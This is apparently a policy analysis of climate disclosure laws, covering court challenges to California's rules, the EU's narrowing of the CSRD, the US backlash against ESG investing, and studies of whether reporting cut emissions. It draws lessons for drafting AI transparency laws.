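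California gave three reasons for the requirement. The court accepted two, informing investors and reducing emissions, and relied on studies of earlier reporting rules for the second. It rejected the third, preventing companies from misleading the public about their environmental record. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that California had not shown that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead anyone. The Chamber had suggested that the state cover only public companies or estimate emissions itself, but the judges did not think the state had to do either.

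The majority applied strict scrutiny to Scope 3 emissions reporting because these figures concern what other businesses and customers do. A company would have to collect data from its suppliers or use industry averages, and the court thought neither source accurate enough to justify the burden. It also considered the link between Scope 3 emissions and investment decisions too remote, and California had offered no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

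The point about accuracy is fair, but the one about investors is less convincing for some industries. Most of an oil company's Scope 3 emissions come from customers burning its product, and few figures are more useful for estimating how a carbon tax would affect its sales.

The court found SB 261's risk reports likely unconstitutional as a whole. To write one, a company has to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and explain how climate change should influence its business. The majority regarded such statements as subjective judgments on a political subject. It thought California could encourage voluntary reports instead, or reduce emissions by regulating them directly.

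This is a serious setback for anyone who wants to copy the TCFD. The court upheld the requirement to disclose emissions figures, which belong to the TCFD's metrics heading, but rejected a law built around the whole framework, including the strategy disclosures that investors most wanted. A narrower law might do better. If California had asked companies only to list their buildings on flood plains and report what floods had cost them, it could have argued that these were facts about their own operations.

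The decision also leaves unclear how far its reasoning extends to ordinary securities law. American public companies already have to discuss their main risks and any known trends that could affect their results, which also requires prediction. SB 261 differs because it covers private companies as well and deals with a single contested subject, and a court might consider either difference important.

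The decision is preliminary because the judges considered only whether the business groups were likely to win, and the trial court has yet to rule on whether the laws are constitutional. Either side could ask a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, and the Supreme Court might take the case. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on 10 November, the day after the decision. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) points out that the trial court must now decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it cannot, the court could strike down the whole law, including the Scope 1 and 2 requirement.

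### Suits against technology and AI transparency laws

Companies have already brought similar challenges to laws on AI and other software. The most direct is a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. The summary covers, for example, the sources of the data, when the developer collected it and whether it includes copyrighted work, but it does not have to list individual works.

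xAI argues that the law compels speech and would expose its trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. California has defended it on appeal as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, nine days after its climate decision, and had not ruled by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

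The climate decision should help California defend AB 2013, because a training-data summary consists mostly of past facts about the developer's own work. But the court connected emissions to investors' decisions, and the law is meant more for consumers. California will have to persuade the judges that the summaries matter to people deciding whether to use a chatbot.

Retailers challenged a New York law that requires shops to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" when software sets prices for individual customers. A federal judge dismissed their suit in October 2025, finding under *Zauderer* that the sentence was factual and uncontroversial. The disclosure's simplicity probably helped it survive the challenge.

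Two earlier Ninth Circuit cases went against California. In September 2024, the court found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech, extremism and disinformation, because the requirement would force them to take positions on contested subjects. In August 2024, it had reached a similar conclusion about a law requiring online businesses to assess whether their products might expose children to harmful material. The court held that the First Amendment applied even though those assessments would have gone to the state in confidence. Drafters therefore cannot assume that a reporting requirement is safe from challenge just because only a regulator will read the reports.

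Opponents of California's SB 53 could use these cases against its requirement that large developers publish a safety framework. The law's defenders could fairly answer that the framework describes how a company handles its own product, whereas the two earlier laws dealt with the content that users see. A court would probably be more willing to uphold SB 53's requirement to report incidents than a requirement to discuss future risk at length.

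### Sorting AI disclosures

The table applies the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to some typical AI disclosures. The examples are invented, and the last column is a rough prediction because no appeals court has yet ruled on this kind of disclosure by frontier developers.

| Disclosure | Example | Closest climate item | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident facts | A stolen password gave an outsider access to our model for nine hours | Scope 1 emissions | Good |
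| Test results | The model completed 12 of 100 hacking tasks | Scope 1 emissions | Fairly good |
| Safeguards in use | Filters screen every request for weapons information | Scope 1 emissions | Fairly good |
| Customers' behaviour | Our estimate of all the fraud that customers commit with the model | Scope 3 emissions | Poor |
| Risk forecasts | The chance that our next model contributes to a disaster | SB 261 | Poor |
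| Mitigation plans | How our strategy should change as AI becomes more dangerous | SB 261 | Poor |

Small changes of wording could move an item from one row to another. A developer can report how long an intrusion lasted, but a requirement to say whether its own negligence was to blame would make it give an opinion against itself. The number of accounts it closed for misuse is a fact about its own conduct, but estimating all misuse of its model means guessing about other people's. Publishing an existing safety plan is closer to factual reporting than writing an essay on what the plan should be.

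An AI disclosure law could survive strict scrutiny, though its chances are poor. Preventing a biological attack is about as compelling an interest as a government can have, and stronger than helping investors compare companies. But the government would also have to show that the specific disclosure it requires helps to prevent an attack and that no less intrusive measure would work. California lost on Scope 3 partly because it had no evidence of this kind. A legislature should collect the evidence before it passes an AI law, perhaps by asking regulators and outside researchers what they did with earlier reports.

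A federal rule under the present securities laws has to pass the SEC's authority test as well, and the two tests favour different disclosures. A model's hacking score is factual enough for the Ninth Circuit, but the SEC would probably consider it too far from a company's business or finances. A discussion of how AI might damage future profits fits securities law better, but it contains more of the prediction that the Ninth Circuit disliked. Only a few items do well on both tests, such as the cost of an AI failure last year or the share of revenue that depends on one supplier's model. Congress would have to pass a new law to require safety disclosures, and that law should require mostly facts.

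Readers could still get forecasts in other ways. The developer could hand over its test results, and a government body could publish its own estimate of the risk, without compelling anyone to express an opinion. The Ninth Circuit suggested state estimates as one alternative to Scope 3 reporting. A government could also reward developers that publish forecasts voluntarily, for example with a safe harbour from some lawsuits.

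Whatever mix of duties the law imposes, each should have its own section and make sense without the others, and the law should state that the rest survive if a court strikes one down. In California, the emissions reporting requirement, under which companies filed their first reports this November, may still be struck down along with a Scope 3 rule that has not yet started.

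## Setting the scope and the cost: the EU cutback and the US backlash

A disclosure law that survives in court can still lose political support, especially if thousands of companies have to pay for reports they find of little use. The EU designed the CSRD to cover about 45,000 companies, then cut that to perhaps 7,000 before most of the original group had reported. In the United States, the backlash spread from the SEC's rule to the investors who wanted climate information, and some of it had little to do with the cost of reporting.

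### Who had to report

The CSRD was to apply first to the largest companies and then to smaller ones. The table gives the original and current tests, as Accountancy Europe lists them.

| Group | Original test | First financial year, as planned | Test from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large listed companies, banks and insurers | More than 500 employees | 2024 | More than 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover |
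| Other large companies | Two of three: more than 250 employees, over €50 million turnover, over €25 million in assets | 2025 | The same |
| Smaller listed companies | All but the very smallest | 2026 | Exempt |
| Non-EU companies | Over €150 million turnover in the EU, and a sizeable subsidiary or branch there | 2028 | Over €450 million turnover in the EU, and a subsidiary or branch with over €200 million |

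Nobody knew exactly how many companies the original tests covered, because a subsidiary can skip its own report if its parent reports for the whole group. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives 30,673 companies if every such subsidiary skipped its report and 76,556 if none did. The Commission assumed that 30% of these subsidiaries would report anyway, which brings the total to about 45,000 companies.

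Many of these "large" companies were fairly modest. A manufacturer with 260 employees and €51 million in sales counted as large. Insurers complained that 99.71% of the insurers in one member state did too, including small regional firms.

According to Mondaq's *EFRAG delivers simplified ESRS to EU Commission*, the first ESRS had 1,073 data points, each a single figure or piece of text that a company might disclose. Some were voluntary, and companies could leave out topics that were not material to them, so the average company reported on about 600.

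### What a report costs

EFRAG (2025) hired two consultancies, Prometeia and Syntesia, to ask companies what their first CSRD reports had cost. The table compares the answers with two earlier official forecasts, one by the Commission and one by the think tank CEPS and the consultancy Milieu.

| Estimate | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Commission forecast, 2020 | €129,000 | €105,000 |
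| CEPS and Milieu forecast, 2022 | €151,000–179,000 | €106,000–134,000 |
| 2025 survey, companies with fewer than 10,000 employees | About €290,000 | €202,000 |
| 2025 survey, companies with more than 10,000 employees | About €2 million | €1.37 million |

The forecasts were averages over nearly 50,000 companies, most of them much smaller than the ones that reported first, so the gap between the forecasts and the survey doesn't mean the forecasters were badly wrong. But for the companies still in scope today, the survey is the better guide, and it points to costs well above the forecasts.

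Assurance, or outside checking, made up just over half of the yearly cost for the smaller group and about two-thirds for the larger one, even though the CSRD requires only limited assurance. A drafter who wants a cheaper rule should therefore first consider how much of the report needs an outside check.

Much of the cost is also fixed. The Commission estimates that the law adds about €90,000 a year, including the audit, to what an average unlisted company would spend anyway. For a company with €50 million in sales, that is 0.18% of sales. A company with €10 billion in sales that spends €1.4 million on its report spends 0.014%. This heavier relative burden on smaller companies is the best argument against a wide scope, and it does not depend on whether climate change is a serious problem.

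### How the duty reached suppliers

The CSRD created work even for companies too small to be covered by it, which officials call the trickle-down effect. For example, a car maker that reports on its value chain needs figures from the firms that make its seats and brakes, so it sends them questionnaires.

EFRAG's consultants estimated that a supplier spends €552 on each request, made up of €100 for access to a data platform and 18 hours of a clerk's time. They assumed that a reporting company with fewer than 10,000 employees sends requests to about 500 main suppliers, so one company's questionnaires could cost other firms €276,000. They also assumed that a typical supplier has 3.5 reporting customers and can reuse work between requests, which reduces each customer's share to about €79,000. These assumptions are rough, but they suggest that an estimate of a law's cost is badly incomplete if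 it covers only the companies the law names.

Under the original CSRD, the ESRS could not require companies to obtain more information from small suppliers than a simplified standard required small listed companies to disclose. This limit applied only to the standard-setters, so a cautious company could still ask its suppliers for more.

### From the Draghi report to the new directive

In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the European Commission had requested. The report called the sustainability reporting framework "a major source of regulatory burden". *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) quotes that line in explaining why the EU narrowed the CSRD.

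The Commission proposed the cut on 26 February 2025, as part of its Omnibus package. It wanted to keep only large companies with more than 1,000 employees, which would have exempted about 35,000 of the 45,000. Parliament and the member states quickly agreed to delay the second group of companies by two years, so those companies never had to report under the original rules. In the final directive, they went further than the Commission by adding the €450 million turnover test. The Commission had estimated that some 3,000 of the 10,000 companies left in its version had lower turnover than that. Subtracting them leaves around 7,000 companies, about 85% fewer than under the original plan.

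The Commission worked out the savings from its own proposal by multiplying the 35,000 exempted companies by the average yearly cost:

- Reporting: 35,000 × €33,640 = about €1.2 billion
- Audit: 35,000 × €56,350 = about €2 billion

Simpler standards for the companies still in scope would save roughly another €0.5 billion. Most of the savings would therefore come from exempting companies entirely rather than from simplifying the reports.

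The revised ESRS followed on 3 July 2026. They cut the number of mandatory data points by 61%, and EFRAG's December 2025 draft had 320 data points, all mandatory. Most of the deleted data points were narrative. A study that EFRAG's consultants cite found that mandatory numerical items had fallen by only 30%, and keeping most of these items should help readers compare companies. The standards entered into force on 10 November 2026, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*.

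The European Commission expects the changes to lower costs by more than 30% per company (*Commission adopts revised sustainability reporting standards*, 2026). A company that has already reported will probably save less, because EFRAG's consultants compared the new costs with what companies would have paid once all the temporary exemptions in the old standards had run out. They estimated that losing the exemptions would add 21% to costs, based on 50 companies, of which only seven had used no exemptions. For the smaller group, the July 2025 draft would have cut the yearly cost to €158,000, which is 35% below the estimated cost without exemptions but 22% below the €202,000 those companies were paying.

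The EU kept double materiality, as EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* confirms. It also kept limited assurance but gave up its plan to tighten it. The EU also dropped its plan for industry-specific standards, which removes the most obvious route to an EU reporting standard for AI developers, although the Commission can still publish guidance for a sector.

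Suppliers got stronger protection. A supplier with no more than 1,000 employees now has a legal right to refuse any CSRD reporting request that goes beyond a short voluntary standard. The reporting company must tell the supplier which questions go beyond that standard and that it may decline them. A contract clause that says otherwise does not bind the supplier. The reporting company can use estimates for any information it does not receive.

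The cap leaves a large gap because it covers only requests made for the CSRD. A customer can still ask the same questions for its own risk management, and a supplier that depends on one big customer may not feel free to refuse.

### The arguments over the cut

Companies told the Commission that many of the indicators helped neither their managers nor their investors. They also said that auditors, lacking a common standard, asked for more than the law required. Smaller firms said their lighter duties made little difference if banks and customers demanded the full set of data anyway. Most of the groups the Commission consulted said they supported the law's aims, but they objected to how much it required and which companies had to comply.

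Many of the intended users of the reports opposed the cut. In early 2025, more than 160 investors managing about €6.6 trillion backed a statement urging the Commission to keep the substance of the rules. The European Central Bank suggested a compromise in which companies with 500 to 1,000 employees would report under simpler standards. Others told the Commission that the change would penalise companies that had already paid to prepare, and that constant revision was itself a burden.

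Some of the arguments against the cut were poor. The Veblen Institute's *Omnibus package* (2025) compares about €5 billion in savings with €36.5 trillion in possible damage from failing to take the energy transition seriously. That comparison would make sense only if disclosure reports prevented the damage, and nobody has shown that they would prevent more than a small fraction of it.

The official analysis is lopsided in the other direction. EFRAG's consultants estimated the savings in euros but described the benefits to readers mostly in words, because those are hard to quantify. An analysis that puts numbers on only one side will nearly always favour a cut. The consultants thought any loss of information would be small and that shorter reports would make up for it. They also cited evidence that readers search most for climate, a company's own workforce and biodiversity. The first two were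 among the topics that lost the most data points.

The Commission also rushed the Omnibus proposals. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, noted that the supporting evidence and cost estimates were in a staff paper published together with the proposals. In November 2025 the Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared the proposals.

On balance, the narrower scope is easier to defend than the way the EU arrived at it. A rule for 45,000 companies was bound to cover thousands whose reports hardly anyone would read. But headcount is a crude guide to how much a company matters, since a chemical plant with 300 workers can do more damage than a consulting firm with 5,000. The Commission must review the law by April 2031 and consider whether to widen the scope again.

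### The SEC's cost estimates

The SEC expected its climate rule to cost American companies similar amounts. In 2022 it estimated that the proposal would cost a larger company $640,000 in the first year and $530,000 each year after. For the narrower 2024 rule, it estimated yearly costs, averaged over ten years, from less than $197,000 to more than $739,000, depending on which requirements applied and what the company already did.

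Supporters replied that investors were already paying for climate data. The consultancy ERM surveyed 39 companies and 35 institutional investors in 2022 and found that the companies spent an average of $533,000 a year on climate disclosure, while the investors spent an average of $1.37 million a year collecting and analysing such data. Ceres, which campaigns for sustainable investing, and Persefoni, which sells carbon-accounting software, commissioned the survey, and both wanted the rule. The sample was also small. Still, if 500 investors each pay to estimate the same company's emissions, it is cheaper for the company to publish them once.

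Cutting the rule back did not prevent the lawsuits, which were mainly about the SEC's authority and not about cost.

### The campaign against ESG investing

Republican state governments had meanwhile acted against the investors. In 2021 Texas barred its public funds from holding shares in financial firms that "boycott" energy companies, and barred public bodies from signing contracts with such firms. A companion law set similar rules for firms that shun the gun industry. In 2023 Florida required managers of public money to consider only financial factors.

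These laws appear to have raised public borrowing costs in Texas. Five large banks stopped underwriting municipal bonds there after the state's laws took effect. The economists Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov estimated that Texan cities and other public borrowers would pay an extra $303 million to $532 million in interest on the $32 billion they borrowed over the following eight months.

Missouri even wrote its own disclosure rule, which required brokers and advisers to get clients to sign a statement before taking social or environmental goals into account. A federal judge struck it down in 2024, partly because it compelled speech. Business groups were making the same objection to California's climate laws.

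Investors also began to leave the coalitions they had formed to act on climate information:

- Insurers left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in large numbers in 2023, after state attorneys general suggested that it might break antitrust law.
- The fund arms of JPMorgan and State Street left Climate Action 100+, the group that presses large emitters, in February 2024.
- The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024 and January 2025, and it closed the following October.
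- BlackRock left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in January 2025, less than two months after Texas and ten other states had sued it, Vanguard and State Street for allegedly conspiring to reduce coal production.

These firms may still care about climate risk. A bank can use emissions data in its own lending decisions without belonging to any group. But acting together became dangerous, which matters because a single investor rarely owns enough of a company to change its behaviour.

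The SEC then moved, in September 2026, to rescind its shareholder-proposal rule, the main tool that small shareholders have. The rule requires a company to put an investor's proposal to a vote at its annual meeting if the subject qualifies and the investor has held enough shares for long enough. The threshold is as low as $2,000 of shares held for three years. Attanayake (2026), in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*, points out that the votes do not bind a company but that its managers can feel pressure to take them seriously. Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, report that lawsuits could pause the rescission, and that some in the market fear a "race to bottom" between states. Texas already lets companies listed on a national exchange require anyone making a proposal to hold at least $1 million of shares or 3% of the company.

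AI disclosure would also be worse off without shareholder proposals. In 2024, union-backed proposals asking Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI won about 37% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix. Neither passed, but ordinary shareholders have few other ways to ask such a question and learn how many others want the answer.

### Which objections would carry over to AI

Critics of climate disclosure had at least three different complaints, which are easiest to tell apart by what would have resolved each one.

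Someone who objects to the *cost* should accept a cheaper rule. Most European business groups seem to have this objection. They asked for and got higher thresholds, fewer data points and fewer questionnaires. The objection would apply fully to an AI rule that covered every company using a chatbot, but it would have little force against a rule for a few developers that each spend billions of dollars a year on computing.

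Someone who objects to *regulatory reach* thinks that the wrong body is making the rule, or that disclosure is a pretext for telling companies how to run themselves, so making the rule cheaper does not address the objection. This was the main complaint against the SEC, and it is the one most likely to recur, since the SEC's chairman and Commissioner Peirce have already made versions of it about AI.

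Other opponents objected to climate policy itself. Texas and West Virginia earn a great deal from fossil fuels, and their governments feared that well-informed investors would withhold money from those industries. For them, better disclosure made the problem worse. AI has no close equivalent yet. Views on AI rules divide less neatly by party, and in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws. But AI companies and their investors have a great deal to lose from strict rules, and in August 2025 some of them, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million behind a political group that opposes strict state regulation. Some opponents also argue that any burden on American developers helps China, and this national-security objection could become as persistent as the fight over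 climate.

Drafters have the most control over cost, but reducing it may not be enough to win over opponents. Opponents of the EU's CSRD largely accepted a smaller version, while opponents of the SEC's climate rule did not.

### Every company that uses AI, or a few developers

The CSRD figures allow a rough estimate of what three possible AI rules would cost. The first would require a yearly AI report from all 45,000 companies originally covered by the CSRD. Suppose that all of them use AI, and that each spends the Commission's figure of €90,000 and sends questionnaires to 20 software and AI suppliers. Each questionnaire costs €552, and each supplier spreads its work over 3.5 customers. The second rule would cover ten frontier developers, each spending €5 million. The third adds a short form for 2,000 companies that use AI in critical services such as hospitals, banks and power grids, at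 €20,000 per company.

| | Every large company that uses AI | Frontier developers only | Frontier developers and critical users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 45,000 | 10 | 2,010 |
| Their own costs | €4.05 billion | €50 million | €90 million |
| Suppliers' costs | €142 million | Almost nothing | €6 million |
| **Total per year** | **€4.19 billion** | **€50 million** | **€96 million** |

The broad rule costs more than 80 times as much as the narrow one. The €90,000 figure is too high for a report on AI alone, since CSRD reports cover many other subjects. But at a quarter of that figure, companies' own costs would still be about €1 billion, or 20 times the total for the narrow rule.

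The narrow rule would also allow much deeper checking. METR spent 27 person-weeks on its assessment of Anthropic. At a generous €10,000 per person-week, that would cost €270,000, so €5 million would pay for 18 such assessments. Under the broad rule, most of the money would go on tens of thousands of reports about routine uses of AI, such as drafting emails.

But frontier developers cannot report harms they never see. If a bank's loan-screening model turns down good applicants, the developer probably won't know, though the bank will. The third version therefore seems the best of the three. It covers the companies where an AI failure would hurt many people at once, for about 2% of the cost of the broad rule.

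The EU's size tests would be a poor way to choose which companies must disclose AI risks. In April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, an AI laboratory, at $32 billion when it had a few dozen employees and no product. It would fall below both the employee and turnover thresholds. A foreign developer that gives its model away might have no turnover in the EU at all. California's computing-power threshold is better, but SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet would avoid them. A test for developers should depend on the model, and a test for users should depend on what the AI system does and how many people rely on it.

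Copying the supplier cap would be a mistake for the same reason. The EU assumed that large companies would be questioning small ones, but in AI the reverse is often true. Under the EU's headcount test, a frontier laboratory with 900 employees would count as a protected supplier. An AI rule should make each developer publish one set of answers to its customers' common questions. Ten such documents could replace most of the questionnaires, and they would cost developers less than replying to thousands of customers individually.

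If a legislature eventually wants to cover ordinary users of AI, it should begin with the short list and add groups after it has seen which reports people use. The EU started with a long list and then cut it, so thousands of companies had hired staff and consultants for reports they no longer have to write. Those companies will be hard to persuade if the EU asks them again in 2031.

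## Measuring whether disclosure changed emissions, prices and investment

The EU estimated the cost of its reporting rules in euros but described most of the benefits only in words. Economists have tried to measure one possible benefit, that companies required to publish their emissions might then emit less. They call this a *real effect*, meaning a change in what companies do rather than in what they report or in their share prices. The best studies suggest that compulsory reporting cut the emissions it covered by roughly 8%, at least for a while. But some American power companies may have cancelled out the reduction by running dirtier operations at plants that did not have to report.

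Nearly all of this evidence concerns emissions figures. Researchers know much less about the effects of the narrative sections about governance and strategy, which make up most of a TCFD report.

### Separating a rule's effect from everything else

Many things besides disclosure rules affect emissions, so most researchers use difference-in-differences, the method Hejrani applied to TCFD supporters. In a hypothetical example, a country requires its listed companies to start reporting in 2013.

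| Average emissions, thousand tonnes | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 | Change from 2012 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that must report | 210 | 200 | 176 | −12% |
| Companies that need not | 315 | 300 | 288 | −4% |

The reporting companies cut their emissions by 12% and the others by 4%, so the estimated effect of reporting is a cut of 8 percentage points. This estimate assumes that emissions in both groups would have fallen at the same rate without reporting, which researchers call *parallel trends*. The assumption is reasonable because emissions in both groups fell by about 5% between 2010 and 2012. If the reporting companies had already been cutting faster before 2013, the 8-point difference might only reflect that earlier trend.

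The method fails if something else affects only one group at the same time. Suppose the country had also introduced a carbon tax in 2013 that cut its companies' emissions by 5 points. The true effect of reporting would then be 3 points, but a reader could not tell that from the table.

### Britain's reporting duty

British companies listed on the main stock exchanges had to publish their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports for financial years ending on or after 30 September 2013. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. All the companies ran factories or other sites in the EU's emissions trading system, so outside verifiers checked their Scope 1 figures in the same way before and after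 the requirement began.

The British companies reduced their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their emissions also fell by 10% to 13% relative to sales or production costs, so the reduction did not come only from producing less. Their gross margins did not change significantly, so the cuts were probably fairly cheap.

It is surprising that the duty had any effect, because each factory's emissions were already in a public EU register and more than two-thirds of the British companies had also volunteered figures to CDP. The duty only required each company to add up the emissions from its sites and print the total in a document that its shareholders receive. If that was enough to cut emissions by 8%, then where companies publish a figure matters a great deal.

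A carbon price could also explain the result, because Britain introduced an extra charge on power generators' emissions in 2013, much like the tax in the invented example. Downar and colleagues therefore left out power stations, and their estimate barely changed when they put them back. The study's main weakness is that, with only 24 companies from one country, it could not rule out every other event that affected large British manufacturers that year.

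The effect also seems to have been temporary. The gap lasted about two years, after which the two groups' emissions converged again. Perhaps the British companies had made the easy savings and the others caught up. The estimate also depends on which sites are counted. The study excluded sites that closed during the period, since most closures probably had other causes, but including them would have raised the estimated cut to about 25%. In a 2020 draft, Downar and colleagues had put the effect at 14% to 18%.

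*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) studied the same duty and, in a version revised in 2021, estimated that it cut emissions by about 16%. The study used emissions that companies had reported to CDP and estimates from commercial data providers. These figures are less reliable than verified factory data, because a company can appear to cut its emissions by changing how it calculates them. Both studies found that emissions fell, but the lower estimate is more reliable.

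The reporting cost per tonne saved by an 8% cut depends on how much a company emits. The British companies in the sample emitted about 808,000 tonnes a year on average, so 8% is about 65,000 tonnes. A CSRD report costs companies with fewer than 10,000 employees €202,000 a year. At that price, a British company with average emissions would pay about €3 for each tonne saved, plus the cost of the cuts themselves. Half of the British companies emitted less than 47,000 tonnes, and a company at that level would pay about €54 a tonne for reporting. A software company that emits a few hundred tonnes would pay thousands of euros a tonne. This is another reason to apply a disclosure rule first to the companies that cause most of the harm.

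### America's factories and power plants

Since 2010, the United States has required large industrial sites, usually those that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program was mainly meant to collect data for future climate policy, but the EPA also published the figures online, starting with the 2010 data in January 2012.

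*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared American industrial sites with Canadian ones, which had already been reporting their emissions publicly for years. After the American sites' emissions data became public, those sites cut their emissions by 7.9% more than the Canadian ones. The cuts did not seem to come from moving production abroad, since they were concentrated in industries that are hard to move, such as cement.

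The comparison with Canada is the weak point. American sites made up 90% of the sample, and many industries had no Canadian sites. Use of cheap shale gas was also growing in the United States in these years, and a factory that switches from oil to gas emits less carbon dioxide. Tomar adjusted for regional gas prices and for trends in each industry, which should remove much of this problem but perhaps not all of it.

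Some of the 7.9% could also come from more flattering calculations, since sites certify their own figures and, by the time of the study, the EPA had never penalised anyone under the programme. But the companies that owned the American sites increased their capital spending relative to Canadian companies, which suggests that at least some of them bought cleaner equipment.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) covers the power plants that the factory study left out. It has a better comparison group, because the government held emissions data for every American plant from 2004 to 2018, including those too small for the new programme. It measures emissions per unit of electricity, so a plant could not lower its rate just by generating less. Plants in the programme reduced this rate by 7% relative to the others. A second calculation, based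 on records of the fuel each plant burned, put the reduction at about 4%.

Many companies owned both exempt plants and plants that had to report their emissions. At these companies' exempt plants, emission rates rose by 25% to 56% relative to exempt plants whose owners had no reporting plants. Yang and colleagues think the companies moved their dirtier operations to the exempt plants, where the public would not see them. Averaged across all of each company's plants, emission rates did not fall significantly. The later journal version of the paper reaches the same conclusion.

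The table gives each estimate with a rough 95% interval calculated from the studies' published test statistics.

| Study | Change measured | Estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downar and colleagues | Total Scope 1 emissions of British companies | 8% cut | 3% to 12% cut |
| Tomar | Total emissions of American industrial sites | 8% cut | 2% to 14% cut |
| Yang and colleagues | Emission rates of reporting power plants | 7% cut | 4% to 10% cut |
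| Yang and colleagues | Average emission rates of companies that own such plants | 7% rise | 7% cut to 24% rise |

The estimate in the last row is much less certain than people who cite it tend to suggest. It is compatible with a large rise, no change, or a cut as big as the one at the reporting plants. Only about 7% of the company-level observations came from companies with no reporting plants, so the comparison group was very small. The lower estimate for the exempt plants, 25%, is also not statistically significant at the usual level. Still, the exempt plants got dirtier in both versions of the test, and their owners had an obvious motive.

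Bauckloh and Pioch (2022) also give reason to doubt that the American programme reduced companies' total emissions. They found that it lowered carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) but not absolute emissions. A growing company can emit less per dollar of sales and still emit more in total.

### Pressure, comparison and fear of new laws

Even if reporting did cause the emissions cuts, anyone drafting a disclosure rule needs to know how. The rule's contents should depend on whether it works because investors sell shares or because engineers compare their boilers.

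Tomar makes a good case that plants cut emissions because their engineers could compare them with rival plants. The American programme publishes data on individual units, such as furnaces, so a plant manager could see for the first time how efficient a rival's equipment was. If managers used the data in this way, the dirtiest plants should have improved most after it came out, and this is roughly what happened. Sites that compared badly with their peers in the 2010 data, which was published in January 2012, made larger cuts during 2012. Their ranking in the 2011 data, which nobody outside the EPA had yet seen, made no difference. The gap between the highest and lowest emitters in each industry also shrank, by 20% to 31% depending on the measure.

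Fear of legislation seems to have helped too. Sites in states whose senators supported climate bills cut emissions about 5% more than other sites. But the same study found no strong evidence of pressure from customers, the general public or the stock market.

In the power-plant study, by contrast, reporting plants owned by S&P 500 companies cut their emission rates by about 11% more than other reporting plants, which Yang and colleagues attribute to investor pressure. Among factories, however, the cuts were larger at sites with private owners. Large listed power companies may have cut more for some other reason, such as easier access to gas or better engineers.

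In another version of *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, Jouvenot and Krueger attribute the British emissions cuts to pressure from large investors, other interested groups and competitors. This is plausible, since an annual report reaches investors more easily than a page on the EPA's website. Tomar has likewise suggested that the SEC climate rule could have reduced emissions in a different way from the EPA's programme.

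Measuring emissions may not be enough to reduce them. American factories had to measure their emissions and report them to the EPA from 2010, but one study found no significant cut until the figures became public. The finding is tentative because most of these sites' emissions had not been measured before 2010, so the study had to estimate them. If it is right, confidential reports to a regulator will probably not change companies' behavior much unless the regulator acts on them.

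### French investors and fossil fuels

Climate disclosure rules were meant to shift investment as well as reduce emissions. The best test of their effect on investment comes from Article 173 of a French law, which from January 2016 required insurers, pension funds and asset managers to report the carbon footprint of their investments, their exposure to climate risk and their contribution to climate goals. The requirement was comply-or-explain, and each investor could choose its own methods. It did not apply to banks.

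*Showing off cleaner hands* (Mésonnier and Nguyen, 2021) used confidential central-bank records of the shares and bonds that euro-area financial institutions held from 2013 to 2019. It compared the French investors that had to report with French banks and with financial institutions in other euro countries, neither of which had to. These comparisons help separate the effect of the rule from changes in French public opinion, which should also affect French banks, and from changes in the insurance business, which should also affect German insurers.

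The investors under the law reduced their holdings of fossil fuel companies by 39% relative to the comparison group, a large and statistically significant effect. They did not necessarily sell 39% of what they had, because the figure also depends on how the comparison group's holdings changed. For example, if their holdings had fallen from 100 to 80 while the comparison group's rose from 100 to 131, the relative fall would also be 39%. The effect was about twice as large for coal and unconventional fuels, such as oil sands, as for ordinary oil and gas.

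The law's timing is the main threat to this result. It took effect a few weeks after governments adopted the Paris climate agreement, when campaigners were pressing financial institutions over their fossil fuel investments. In May 2015, before parliament had passed the law, AXA, one of the largest of these institutions, promised to sell €500 million of coal investments. Comparing the investors with French banks deals with part of this problem, but the campaigners may well have treated insurers and banks differently.

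Mésonnier and Nguyen calculate that the French investors sold about €28 billion of fossil fuel securities, or bought that much less than they otherwise would have. When a fund sells an oil company's shares, someone else buys them, and the company loses no money in the trade. The sales hurt the company financially only if they make it more expensive to borrow or issue new shares. The fossil fuel companies in the data, which covers the whole world, had issued shares and bonds with a market value of about €4.9 trillion, so €28 billion is less than 1% of that. Financial institutions in the euro area as a whole increased their fossil fuel holdings during the same period, from €377 billion to €488 billion.

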